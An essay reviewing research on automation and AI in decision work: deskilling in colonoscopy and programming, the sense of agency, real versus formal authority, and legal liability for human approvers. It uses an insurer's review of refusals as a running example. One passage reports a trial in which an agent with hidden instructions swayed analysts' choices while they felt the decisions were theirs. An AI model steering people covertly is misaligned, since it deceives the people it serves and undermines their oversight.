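The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what automation leaves for human operators to do in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about automated factories and aircraft. Designers often automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable. They first automate the tasks they can specify in advance, which tend to be routine, and leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator watches the machine and takes over when it fails.

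Machines tend to fail when conditions are unusual, so the person who takes over needs more skill than someone doing the job on an ordinary day. But the skill of controlling a process by hand fades without use, and operators learn how the process behaves only by acting on it and seeing what happens. Automation takes away this practice. Bainbridge argued that after some years of monitoring, a formerly experienced operator may in effect be inexperienced. People who ran a plant by hand would arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for its current state, but an operator who takes over in an emergency has no time to do this.

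Bainbridge also argued that if a computer is given decisions because it makes them better than people do, its supervisor cannot check them by redoing them, and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Employers were relying on skills that the first supervisors of automated plants had learned by running those plants by hand. The next generation would not have those skills. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because the people who watch them get the least practice.

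The same could happen at an insurer. Its software settles ordinary asthma requests correctly, but people are still needed for difficult ones, such as the patient with palpitations. Reviewers learn roughly how long patients stay on an inhaler, and why they stop, by deciding thousands of ordinary cases. If they have mostly pressed Approve instead, they may not notice that stopping after two weeks is unusual.

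Bainbridge's argument is weaker where software reliably sends the hard cases to people. Suppose one request in ten is hard. An open-file reviewer who decides 30 requests a day gets three hard ones. If software settles the easy requests, the same reviewer might decide ten hard ones a day. The reviewer would then get more practice with hard cases, but less with the ordinary cases that show what is normal. The argument applies better to an autopilot that works for months before it fails. It also applies to confirmation review, where hard cases arrive unmarked among the easy ones, with an answer already attached.

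Some evidence from aviation suggests that automation weakens mental skills more than manual ones. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and handle the controls, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. The study had no earlier tests of these pilots for comparison, so it can't show that their skills had declined. But if mental skills do fade first, reviewers are in a worse position than pilots, because their work is almost entirely mental.

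### The Polish colonoscopy study

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The doctors still had to examine the whole bowel themselves, so this was not a confirmation workflow. The software was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors continued to do some examinations without it.

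The study compared 795 examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the software was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

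However, other things changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The doctors may have been more rushed, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it.

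After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found 31% lower odds of detecting an adenoma. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, suspects that other differences between the patients remained. Zhou also notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, the stage when they inspect the bowel.

The study had no comparison group of centres that never used AI, and detection rates can drift for other reasons. AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports on more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals. Detection rose by 4 percentage points at the sites that adopted AI and fell slightly at those that did not.

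The Polish results with the AI switched on give another reason to doubt that lost skill explains the decline. Doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% when they worked alone before the software was introduced. Lost skill could explain this only if the AI failed to make up for the loss, but most randomised trials have found that such software raises detection. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, detection would have fallen both with and without the AI. However, the difference is small enough to be due to chance, so this evidence is not decisive.

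Even if the AI caused the whole decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Someone with 27 years of practice is unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like within three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without AI, and they cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during AI-assisted examinations. A doctor who is used to waiting for a mark on the screen may keep waiting for one when the AI is off. That habit might fade soon after the software is removed, without the practice needed to regain a forgotten skill.

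### Replies and later studies

In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret its findings more favourably, as what they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and focus on other parts, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel or judging which growths matter. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills they need when the tool is absent or wrong.

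In the Polish study, the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, which fits this interpretation. But they were rare enough that the study could have missed a real decline, and nobody measured whether the doctors improved at anything else. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested how doctors perform after AI is taken away. Thirteen Norwegian doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, and performed 5,013 colonoscopies in all. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

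| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group changed between the first and last stages by more than chance could explain. Yuichi Mori worked on both this trial and the Polish study. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results are compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the Polish doctors' decline may be temporary. A temporary decline would fit a change in attention better than a loss of skill.

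However, the Norwegian trial does not rule out a lasting loss. Its estimate for the experienced doctors is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors had about a year and a half more practice by the last stage, so ordinary learning may have hidden a loss. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was removed.

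A three-year Japanese study by Taishi Okumura and colleagues also found no decline. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors performed 4,712 colonoscopies with or without AI. Doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving at examinations without AI, while those who started with low rates did not change significantly. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed the result but noted that it came from a single centre and that the research team included developers of the software. Doctors may also have improved over the three years for reasons unrelated to AI.

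These few studies make up most of the direct evidence on doctors. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, systematically reviewed 22 papers and listed 17 concerns about skills ranging from physical examination to talking with patients. Six of the papers were interview studies, and the rest were reviews, essays and opinion pieces. Such papers can record what doctors fear and suggest how skills might be lost, but they don't measure whether anyone has become worse at medicine. They also differed on whether relying too much on AI is a cause of deskilling or a result of it.

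The journal accepted that review eight days before the Polish study appeared. Sánchez, reviewing the literature in 2026, still found direct evidence only in the Polish study. In a survey of American health workers, 77% of physicians said they were worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026).

### Programmers learning a new library

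Learning is easier to study in a good experiment, since researchers can give beginners the same material and randomly decide who gets AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026) did this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* with 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for programs that do several things at once.

Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio and were told to work as fast as possible. Half also had access to an AI assistant that could write complete, correct solutions. Afterwards, everyone took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI.

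The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. That is about 15 percentage points, though the paper gives 17. Anthropic, which employs Tamkin, reports averages of 50% with AI and 67% without. The AI group was about two minutes faster on average, which could be due to chance. Everyone in that group finished both tasks, but four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

The gap was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code. The group without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which probably taught them more about the errors that occur in Trio code. An employer who judged the two groups only by their finished code would have preferred the AI group and missed this difference.

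Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group and sorted its members by how they had used the assistant.

| Way of using the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
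| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

People in the last three rows learned about as much as those without AI, or more. All three groups tried to understand the code, and two of them let the AI write some of it. The third row is more worrying for confirmation workflows, because these programmers kept asking the AI whether their code was right, and they were the slowest and scored the lowest.

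However, the programmers chose these ways of working themselves, and the groups are tiny. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better prepared, and those who repeatedly asked the AI for fixes may already have been lost. The randomised comparison shows that access to AI reduced learning on average, but not that telling people to ask about concepts would prevent this.

The quiz also came right after the tasks, so we don't know whether the gap would have lasted. A programmer who used Trio every day for a month might catch up. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with coding agents, because people using agents don't have to stop and work out what to ask. That is plausible, but the trial tested only a chat assistant.

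### Never-skilling and decline in trained people

The programmers who scored badly did not know Trio beforehand, so they had no skill in it to lose. In *Deskilling dilemma*, El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026) call this never-skilling, "the failure to develop essential skills in the first place". Natali and colleagues call much the same thing "upskilling inhibition" and distinguish it from deskilling.

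In 2018 Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues published a study of trained accountants who had used an automated system that did not use AI for more than a decade. Scientific American reports that when their employer took the system away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. They could still compare their work with what they used to do, and people generally relearn a forgotten skill faster than they first learned it.

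A trainee who has always worked with the machine has no earlier performance to compare with, so to detect never-skilling, an employer would have to test trainees without the machine and compare them with people who trained differently. The employer can't detect it from output alone, because the trainee's approved drafts may be as good as anyone's. The employer may not notice the problem until the older staff retire and no one is left who can tell when a draft is wrong.

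Never-skilling can happen even when nobody is lazy. In *Shadow Learning* (2019), Matthew Beane studied trainee surgeons as hospitals adopted surgical robots. In open surgery, the senior surgeon needs help, so the trainee takes part. With a robot, the senior surgeon can do almost everything alone, usually faster and with less risk to the patient, and many trainees mostly watched. The insurer's trainees could similarly lose practice if software settled the simple requests that new reviewers used to learn on.

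But AI can also help trainees learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies on their own than conventionally trained ones. The study was retrospective and covered only six doctors, so the groups may have differed in ability. A plausible explanation is that marks on the screen show beginners growths they would have missed, which helps them learn what to look for. Trio's learners, by contrast, received finished code, which didn't show them what they had failed to understand.

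### New skills and unnecessary ones

Data on how people use coding agents are more encouraging than the Trio trial. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read each session and rated how much the user appeared to know about the task. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert if they told the agent exactly which accounting rules a program had to enforce and noticed when the program broke one.

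Sessions with novices ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for intermediate and more advanced users. Verified success required evidence such as passing tests or the user's confirmation. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for other users. The agent took about 12 actions for each instruction from an expert and five for each instruction from a novice.

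Knowing how to program mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Many users seem to have kept much of the judgement while handing over the execution, the opposite of what critics of confirmation workflows fear.

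These figures show a correlation. Anthropic compared sessions with similar types of work and value, but the model inferred expertise partly from whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user. A session that went well for other reasons could make its user look more expert. Claude Code users also choose their own tasks and give instructions, unlike a reviewer who receives a queue of finished recommendations.

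The figures also do not contradict Shen and Tamkin. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a "stock-formation gap" between using a skill one already has and forming a new one. Anthropic's data show that people who know their field get more from an agent, but most of them presumably learned it before agents existed. Their employers may be relying on skills that the next generation will lack, as Bainbridge said of the first automated plants.

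Some skills may not be worth keeping. Few people regret that accountants no longer add long columns of figures by hand. A theoretical model in *Training for Obsolescence?* (2025) divides a skill that AI can perform into three levels. Basic knowledge keeps its value because people need it to direct and check the AI, and advanced expertise because they need it to design and supervise complex systems. Workers at the middle level compete directly with the AI and earn little from their skill.

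The model assumes this pattern without establishing it. If the pattern holds, it creates a problem for training, because people normally have to pass through the middle level to reach the top. Someone deciding whether to spend five years at that level might reasonably choose another career, even though employers will later need the experts.

### Skills a reviewer has to keep

To catch a wrong refusal in the asthma case, a reviewer has to suspect that two weeks on an inhaler needs explaining. They must then find the palpitations in the notes, recognise that these may indicate an intolerance or a heart problem, and justify the change. They can forget the insurer's billing codes or how to draft a refusal letter without getting worse at catching such errors.

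Shen and Tamkin divide programming skill in a similar way. To check AI-written code, people need to find errors, read code and understand the ideas behind it. Remembering the exact wording of commands matters less, so the quiz left out code writing. But people may still need to write code to learn how to check it. The programmers without AI seem to have become better at finding errors because they had to fix their own mistakes. A beginner might therefore need to write a lot of code in training, even for a job that will involve writing very little. An experienced programmer could probably stop writing code with less harm.

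Reviewers also need less skill when the output is easy to test. A patient can tell that a crown hurts without being able to make one, and a manager can see whether a program produces the right invoice. In *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, Rousse and Scapini (2026) expect more and more professionals to supervise work they could not do themselves. They argue that such people need the judgement to tell work that suits the situation from work that merely follows the procedure. Judging this seems feasible where results are visible, but it is much harder where the reviewer can only test the output by reasoning through the case again. The insurance reviewer usually has to do this because nobody reports what happened to the patient.

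Rousse and Scapini also warn that AI may remove the junior jobs in which people have developed this judgement. They describe supervising AI as a new kind of expertise, but it would still depend on the training those jobs provided or on some replacement for it.

Even a modest decline in skill can make a review step useless. In the earlier example, the reviewer caught 40% of the software's 50 errors but added 19, leaving 49. If years of approving reduce the share caught to 30%, the reviewer misses 35 errors and still adds 19, for a total of 54. The insurer would then do better without the review, though the reviewer's agreement rate would rise only from 96.1% to 96.6%.

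### Measuring the sense of agency

Approving may also change people's sense of agency, which is the experience of being the author of one's own actions and the effects of those actions. Researchers can ask people how much control they felt, but the answers may reflect what people think they ought to say. Many researchers therefore also use an indirect measure called intentional binding.

Patrick Haggard, Sam Clark and Jeri Kalogeras introduced it in *Voluntary Action and Conscious Awareness* (2002). Participants watched a fast clock hand, pressed a key whenever they liked, and heard a tone 250 milliseconds later. They then reported where the hand had been when they pressed the key or when they heard the tone. Compared with a key press or a tone on its own, they placed the press about 15 milliseconds later and the tone about 46 milliseconds earlier. The interval between them therefore seemed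 to last about 189 milliseconds:

250 − 15 − 46 = 189

When the researchers instead made the participants' fingers twitch with a magnetic pulse to the brain, the two events seemed further apart than they were. Haggard and colleagues concluded that the mind draws an intended action and its effect together in time. On this view, the shorter the interval seems, the stronger the sense of agency.

Critics doubt that intention causes intentional binding, the apparent shortening of the time between an action and its result. Marc Buehner, in *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future* (2012), found that the interval also seemed shorter when a machine pressed the key, which suggests that people perceive any cause and its effect as closer together in time. In *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (2019), by Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues, participants kept still while watching a virtual-reality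 replay of their own earlier hand movement, and the interval seemed about as short as when they moved. John Dewey and Günther Knoblich (2014) found that people with stronger binding did not report feeling more control. A change in binding is therefore weak evidence of a change in the sense of agency unless other measures support it.

Bruno Berberian and colleagues (2012) used both kinds of measure in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*. Participants supervised an aircraft in a flight simulator and had to avoid other aircraft, with four levels of automation. At the lowest level, they chose a manoeuvre and entered it themselves, and at the highest, the system did both while they watched. They then estimated the time between the command and the message reporting its result, and rated how much control they had felt.

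As automation increased, the interval between action and outcome seemed longer and participants reported less control. Because the two measures agree, the result is more convincing than the time estimates alone would be. But participants at the higher levels of automation also had less to do, and boredom or wandering attention could affect how people estimate time. The experiment supports the claim that people who hand over more steps of a task feel less that they caused the result. It did not test whether they also supervised less carefully, or what happens after years of such work.

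*The Perceived Influence of AI on the Craftsmanship of Physicians* (Lamberts, Brinkman and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 20 Dutch hospital physicians about what made them good at their work and what AI might change. The researchers started from the sociologist Richard Sennett's definition of craftsmanship, "the desire to do a job well for its own sake". Interviews can cover a career, but they depend on what people are able and willing to report.

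The physicians described their craft as a commitment to the best possible care through human judgement, empathy and an understanding of the patient's situation. They thought AI could help with documentation and with combining data, which might leave more time for patients. They regarded empathy and ethical judgement as hard to replace. But they worried about losing skills and professional autonomy, and about having less room for independent judgement.

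Lamberts and colleagues conclude that AI mainly changes working conditions, such as a physician's autonomy, which in turn affect personal commitment. The simulator could not measure this effect. A physician may accept losing control over paperwork but mind a great deal about losing control over a diagnosis, although both would count as more automation. However, the interviews recorded perceptions and expectations, and the researchers let each physician decide what counted as AI. The hospitals and companies running the project also supplied the contacts, so the physicians may have been unusually interested in the subject.

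### Feeling in charge and being in charge

In the flight simulator, participants could see the system taking over, and their sense of control fell as their actual control did. Sense of control can differ from actual control when the machine's influence is harder to see. In Anthropic's trial with hidden instructions, about half of the analysts felt that the recommendation was more their own than the agent's, although the agent had swayed most of the choices behind it.

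In *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley proposed that such cases arise because people infer that their will caused an action, rather than observing it directly. On their account, people feel they caused an action when a thought comes just before it, matches it, and no other cause is apparent. In one experiment, a participant and a researcher's accomplice moved a cursor together over pictures of small objects. Sometimes the accomplice forced it to stop on a particular object, such as a swan. Participants were more inclined to think they had intended the stop if they had heard the word "swan" through headphones about a second earlier.

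A confirmation screen can meet the same conditions. The reviewer reads "Refuse: preventive treatment incomplete", thinks the patient should have tried the inhaler for longer, and presses the button. The thought comes before the button press and matches the result, and nobody else is in the room. The reviewer can sincerely feel that the decision was theirs, even if they would have approved the visit after reading "Approve: patient cannot tolerate inhaler".

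A small amount of control can also have a large effect on how people feel about a machine. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2018) asked people to forecast students' test scores and offered them an imperfect formula to help. People were much more willing to use the formula if they could adjust its forecasts. It made little difference whether they could change a forecast by ten percentile points or by only two. Using the formula need not be a mistake, since it usually forecast better than they did. But the result means an insurer could make reviewers more content with its software by adding a Change button that they hardly ever use.

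People can also have real control without feeling it. A Cigna medical director who signed 50 refusals in ten seconds may not have experienced any of them as a decision, yet the company would not have refused the claims that way without the signature. A reviewer who opens every file and corrects the software whenever it is wrong may still feel little control because someone else controls the screen, the queue and the criteria.

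Whether a reviewer is in charge of a decision depends on whether they would have noticed and decided the same way if the software had recommended the opposite. Reviewers cannot reliably tell this from how the decision felt, because they saw only one recommendation. An insurer could test it by giving similar reviewers the same old cases with different recommendations. If their decisions follow the recommendation even when the evidence in the file supports the opposite decision, the software largely determines the outcome, however strongly the reviewers feel that they decided.

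## Responsibility and law when a person only approves

The insurer's refusal letter carries the reviewer's name even when software determines nearly every outcome. If the asthma patient's palpitations turn out to come from a heart condition, the family will want to know why the reviewer signed, and a court or a medical board may too.

### Formal and real authority

The distinction between formal authority (the right to decide) and real authority (effective control) comes from Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). In their model, a manager has the right to choose a project but does not yet know which projects are any good. The manager and a subordinate each put some effort into finding out. If the manager finds out, the manager chooses. If only the subordinate finds out, the subordinate proposes a favourite and the manager accepts it, because a blind choice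 could be disastrous and the favourite will probably do. Suppose the manager finds out with probability m and the subordinate with probability s. Then

chance that the manager really decides = m

chance that the subordinate really decides = (1 − m) × s

The manager has the same formal authority whatever these numbers are.

In confirmation review, the reviewer acts as the manager and the software as the subordinate. The software always has a proposal, so s is 1. The reviewer with 420 cases a day had time to open about 25 files, which makes m about 6% and leaves the software with real authority over the other 94%. With 30 cases a day, the same reviewer could open every file, and m would be 100%, with no change to the job description. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that affect a subordinate's real authority, and a long review queue involves both.

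The comparison fails in one important respect. When managers in the model lose control, they benefit because subordinates who expect to get their way work harder to find good projects, but software has no such motive. The insurer employs the reviewer, buys the software and sets the quota, so it may lose very little control when real authority passes from the reviewer to the machine. It may even gain some, since it can adjust the software's criteria more easily than a doctor's opinions.

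### Knowledge and control

Aristotle argued in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people are not to blame for what they do under compulsion or through ignorance. Most philosophers still hold a similar view, that a person is responsible for an action only if they had control over it and knew, or were in a position to know, what they were doing.

The reviewer seems to have control, because the Change button is always there. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that responsibility depends on a different kind of control. In their example, Sally is learning to drive and steers the car to the right. Her instructor has a second set of controls and would have forced the car to the right if she had tried to go anywhere else. Sally could not have made the car go another way, but she had what Fischer and Ravizza call guidance control, because she steered it herself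 for her own reasons. Guidance control requires that the action come from the person's own process for responding to reasons, so that good enough reasons to act differently would at least sometimes have led to a different action.

A reviewer who approves from the summary is in nearly the opposite position to Sally. This reviewer could have pressed Change, but the habit of pressing Approve cannot respond to the palpitations, because they never appear on the screen. A reviewer who opens the file has both kinds of control.

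The knowledge condition is harder to apply, because ignorance excuses people only when it is not their own fault. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), Holly Smith discusses a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen without knowing that this can cause blindness, having never read the journal that explained the danger. Any blame must first be for not reading it. A reviewer with 30 cases a day who leaves the asthma file unopened is much like this doctor, but one with 420 has to leave about 395 files unopened, and it is hard to call leaving this particular one a fault.

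A reviewer who signs hundreds of refusals a day without reading the files still knows that some of them are probably wrong, and that patients will take the signature to mean a doctor has considered their case. The reviewer may therefore be responsible for a misleading signature without being fully responsible for the wrong refusal. The manager who set the quota meets both conditions more fully, because the manager chose the number and can work out how many files it leaves unread.

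Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that machines that learn may cause harm for which nobody meets the conditions of responsibility, because even their makers cannot predict what they will do. An insurer's software might occasionally cause such harm. But when the harm results from giving a reviewer one minute per case, there is no responsibility gap, because somebody set that time limit.

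### Where the blame lands

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that blame for a failure in an automated system tends to fall on the person nearest the machine, even if that person had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but in a moral crumple zone the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

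One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only that the system had signalled the valve to close, and the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Much of the public discussion afterwards was about the operators' mistakes.

A later case both supports and complicates Elish's argument. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators found that the software was not designed to expect pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly, and that Vasquez had been looking at her phone. She was at fault on almost any view, so the complaint has to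 be about how prosecutors divided the blame between her and Uber.

Elish chose cases to illustrate the idea, so they cannot show how common it is. Surveys give some sense of that. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that Johns Hopkins University researchers found people consistently viewed physicians as more liable than the AI's vendor, the health system that adopted it or the regulator. Radiologists seem to expect this liability. The paper *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

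Insurance has so far been different, in that the patients in the Cigna case sued the company and not the medical directors who had signed the denials of their claims. A large company with a written promise to its customers is a better target for a lawsuit than an employee, and the batch signing was company policy.

In November 2026, according to Bettelheim, the American Medical Association called for laws that would shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients, and require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations. Clinicians would then take less of the blame for a machine's errors, but a complete shield would also remove one of their reasons for checking its output.

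In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green compared 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms with research on how well people do this. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. The policies also do harm by making flawed systems easier to adopt. An agency can answer critics of an algorithm by pointing out that a human makes the final decision, and the vendor can say the same when something goes wrong.

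The diligent reviewer in the earlier example left 49 errors, compared with 50 from the software alone. An insurer employing this reviewer could truthfully say that a doctor reviews every refusal. If regulators approved the software because of that statement, patients would be worse off than if nobody had promised a review, since the regulators might otherwise have examined the 50 errors.

The argument holds only if oversight is mostly ineffective and the agency would have to drop or improve the system without the oversight rule. Whether these conditions are met varies from case to case. The first was not met on the coding benchmark, where people raised a weak agent's success rate from under 1% to 31%. If the second is not met because the agency would have used the same system without a reviewer, even a poor reviewer may be an improvement, provided they do not add more errors than they catch.

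### The case for a named approver

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify what they did, the forum can question them and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. On this definition, a person can be accountable for a decision without being to blame for it. Defenders of confirmation workflows can therefore accept nearly everything Elish and Green say about blame and still want a named person to sign each decision. When a doctor signs, for example, the patient can write to that doctor, a lawyer can question them under oath, and a licensing board can discipline them.

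A doctor who makes decisions for an insurer can be answerable to a medical board. John Murphy, medical director of Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Arizona, refused to approve a patient's gallbladder operation. The surgeon operated anyway, found a diseased gallbladder and complained to the state medical board. Murphy objected that he had made an insurance decision and was not practising medicine. In *Murphy v. Board of Medical Examiners* (1997), the state's Court of Appeals held that the board could review his decision. If no doctor had made the decision, the surgeon would have had no complaint to bring to the board.

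But questioning someone is useful only if they can explain the decision. Murphy had his own reasons, but a reviewer who read a one-line summary can only repeat it. They may do so sincerely, as the analysts in Anthropic's trial did when they gave the agent's arguments as their own.

An appeal also does not require anyone to have approved the original decision. An insurer could let software refuse a visit, say so in the letter, and offer the patient a quick appeal to a doctor who reads the whole file. That patient would know what had happened and whom to ask. When a reviewer only confirms the software's refusal, the letter suggests that a doctor has already considered the case, and the patient may decide that an appeal is hopeless. Naming the approver helps most when an outside body can demand the records, as Arizona's medical board could.

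### What mock jurors think of disagreement

If approvers may have to answer for their decisions, it matters how others judge an approver who disagrees with the machine. In June 2025 the journal NEJM AI published a test of this by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the experiment.

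More than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist who was being sued for missing something on a scan. In one case it was bleeding in the brain, and the patient suffered brain damage; in the other it was lung cancer, and the patient died. The researchers randomly varied whether an AI had also examined the scan, what it had found, and whether participants learned how often the AI was wrong. Participants then decided, as a juror would, whether the radiologist was liable.

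| Brain-bleed case | Participants who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI found the bleed | 73% |
| AI also missed it, and participants learned its error rate | about 33% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. The share who sided with the patient rose by about 17 percentage points when an AI had spotted the bleed. When the AI had missed it, the share differed by six points, which could easily be chance with groups of this size. In the lung cancer case, 79% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer.

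The error rate in the last row is the false omission rate, the share of the AI's all-clear results that are wrong. Learning it presumably reminded participants that such scans can be hard to read. Bettelheim reports that learning error rates also made participants more lenient towards radiologists who had disagreed with the AI. Bernstein's explanation is that people tend to assume AI is always right until somebody tells them otherwise.

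Suppose the AI flags possible bleeds in 100 patients, and the radiologist correctly believes that 95 of the flags are false alarms but cannot tell which. If the radiologist dismisses them all and the five patients with bleeds sue, juries like these would side with three or four of them. If the radiologist orders further scans for all 100, nobody sues. The scans may well be worth doing for a brain bleed. They might not be for a less serious condition or with a worse AI, but the radiologist would still be less likely to be sued after agreeing with the flag. Bernstein worries about this kind of defensive medicine, which costs money and makes patients anxious.

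The incentive is weaker for the AI's all-clear results. Half the participants still found against a radiologist who accepted one and missed a bleed, so radiologists have good reason to keep looking. The participants may have been fair, since ignoring a correct warning can be more careless than missing something without one. Whether ignoring it was careless depends on how many of the warnings are false, so jurors need the error rates.

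Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, found a similar pattern among people who had more medical knowledge. They asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians about a cancer patient harmed by chemotherapy. The doctor had given a standard or nonstandard dose, and had followed or rejected the advice of the hospital's AI. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision. German courts rely heavily on medical experts in such cases, so physicians' opinions matter there roughly as jurors' do in the United States.

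| Raters and dose | AI recommended this dose | AI recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Americans, standard | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Americans, nonstandard | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| German physicians, standard | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| German physicians, nonstandard | 6.1 | 5.3 |
| German public, standard | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| German public, nonstandard | 4.8 | 4.7 |

In every row, respondents judged the same treatment with the same result more reasonable if the AI had recommended it. Chance could explain the gap for German physicians judging the standard dose and for the German public judging the nonstandard dose, but not the other four gaps.

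Tacconelli and colleagues describe their result differently, saying that a doctor who rejected standard advice looked worse than one who accepted it, while accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice looked about equally reasonable. The two descriptions are compatible, because a doctor who follows unusual advice gains the AI's support but loses the support of normal practice, and the effects roughly cancel out. The differences were small, and the average rating was on the favourable side of the scale in all twelve conditions.

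Real juries hear experts and argue with one another, so these percentages do not predict verdicts. American juries will also seldom judge an insurance reviewer in this way, because the Supreme Court held in *Aetna Health v. Davila* (2004) that federal law blocks suits of this kind over coverage decisions by employers' health plans. But a supervisor or auditor who hears about a bad outcome may reason as the participants did. A reviewer who refused the asthma patient's visit after the software recommended approving it would then be harder to defend than one who agreed with a recommendation to refuse.

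A follow-up study suggests that employers can change this incentive. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes mock jurors who considered a similar case. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 53% (74 of 140) when the radiologist read it twice. AJMC (2026) notes that the second figure is close to the result without any AI. The second reading did not find the abnormality, so the jurors were giving credit for effort. This encourages real checking, but it could also encourage second readings done mainly for the record.

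### European data protection law

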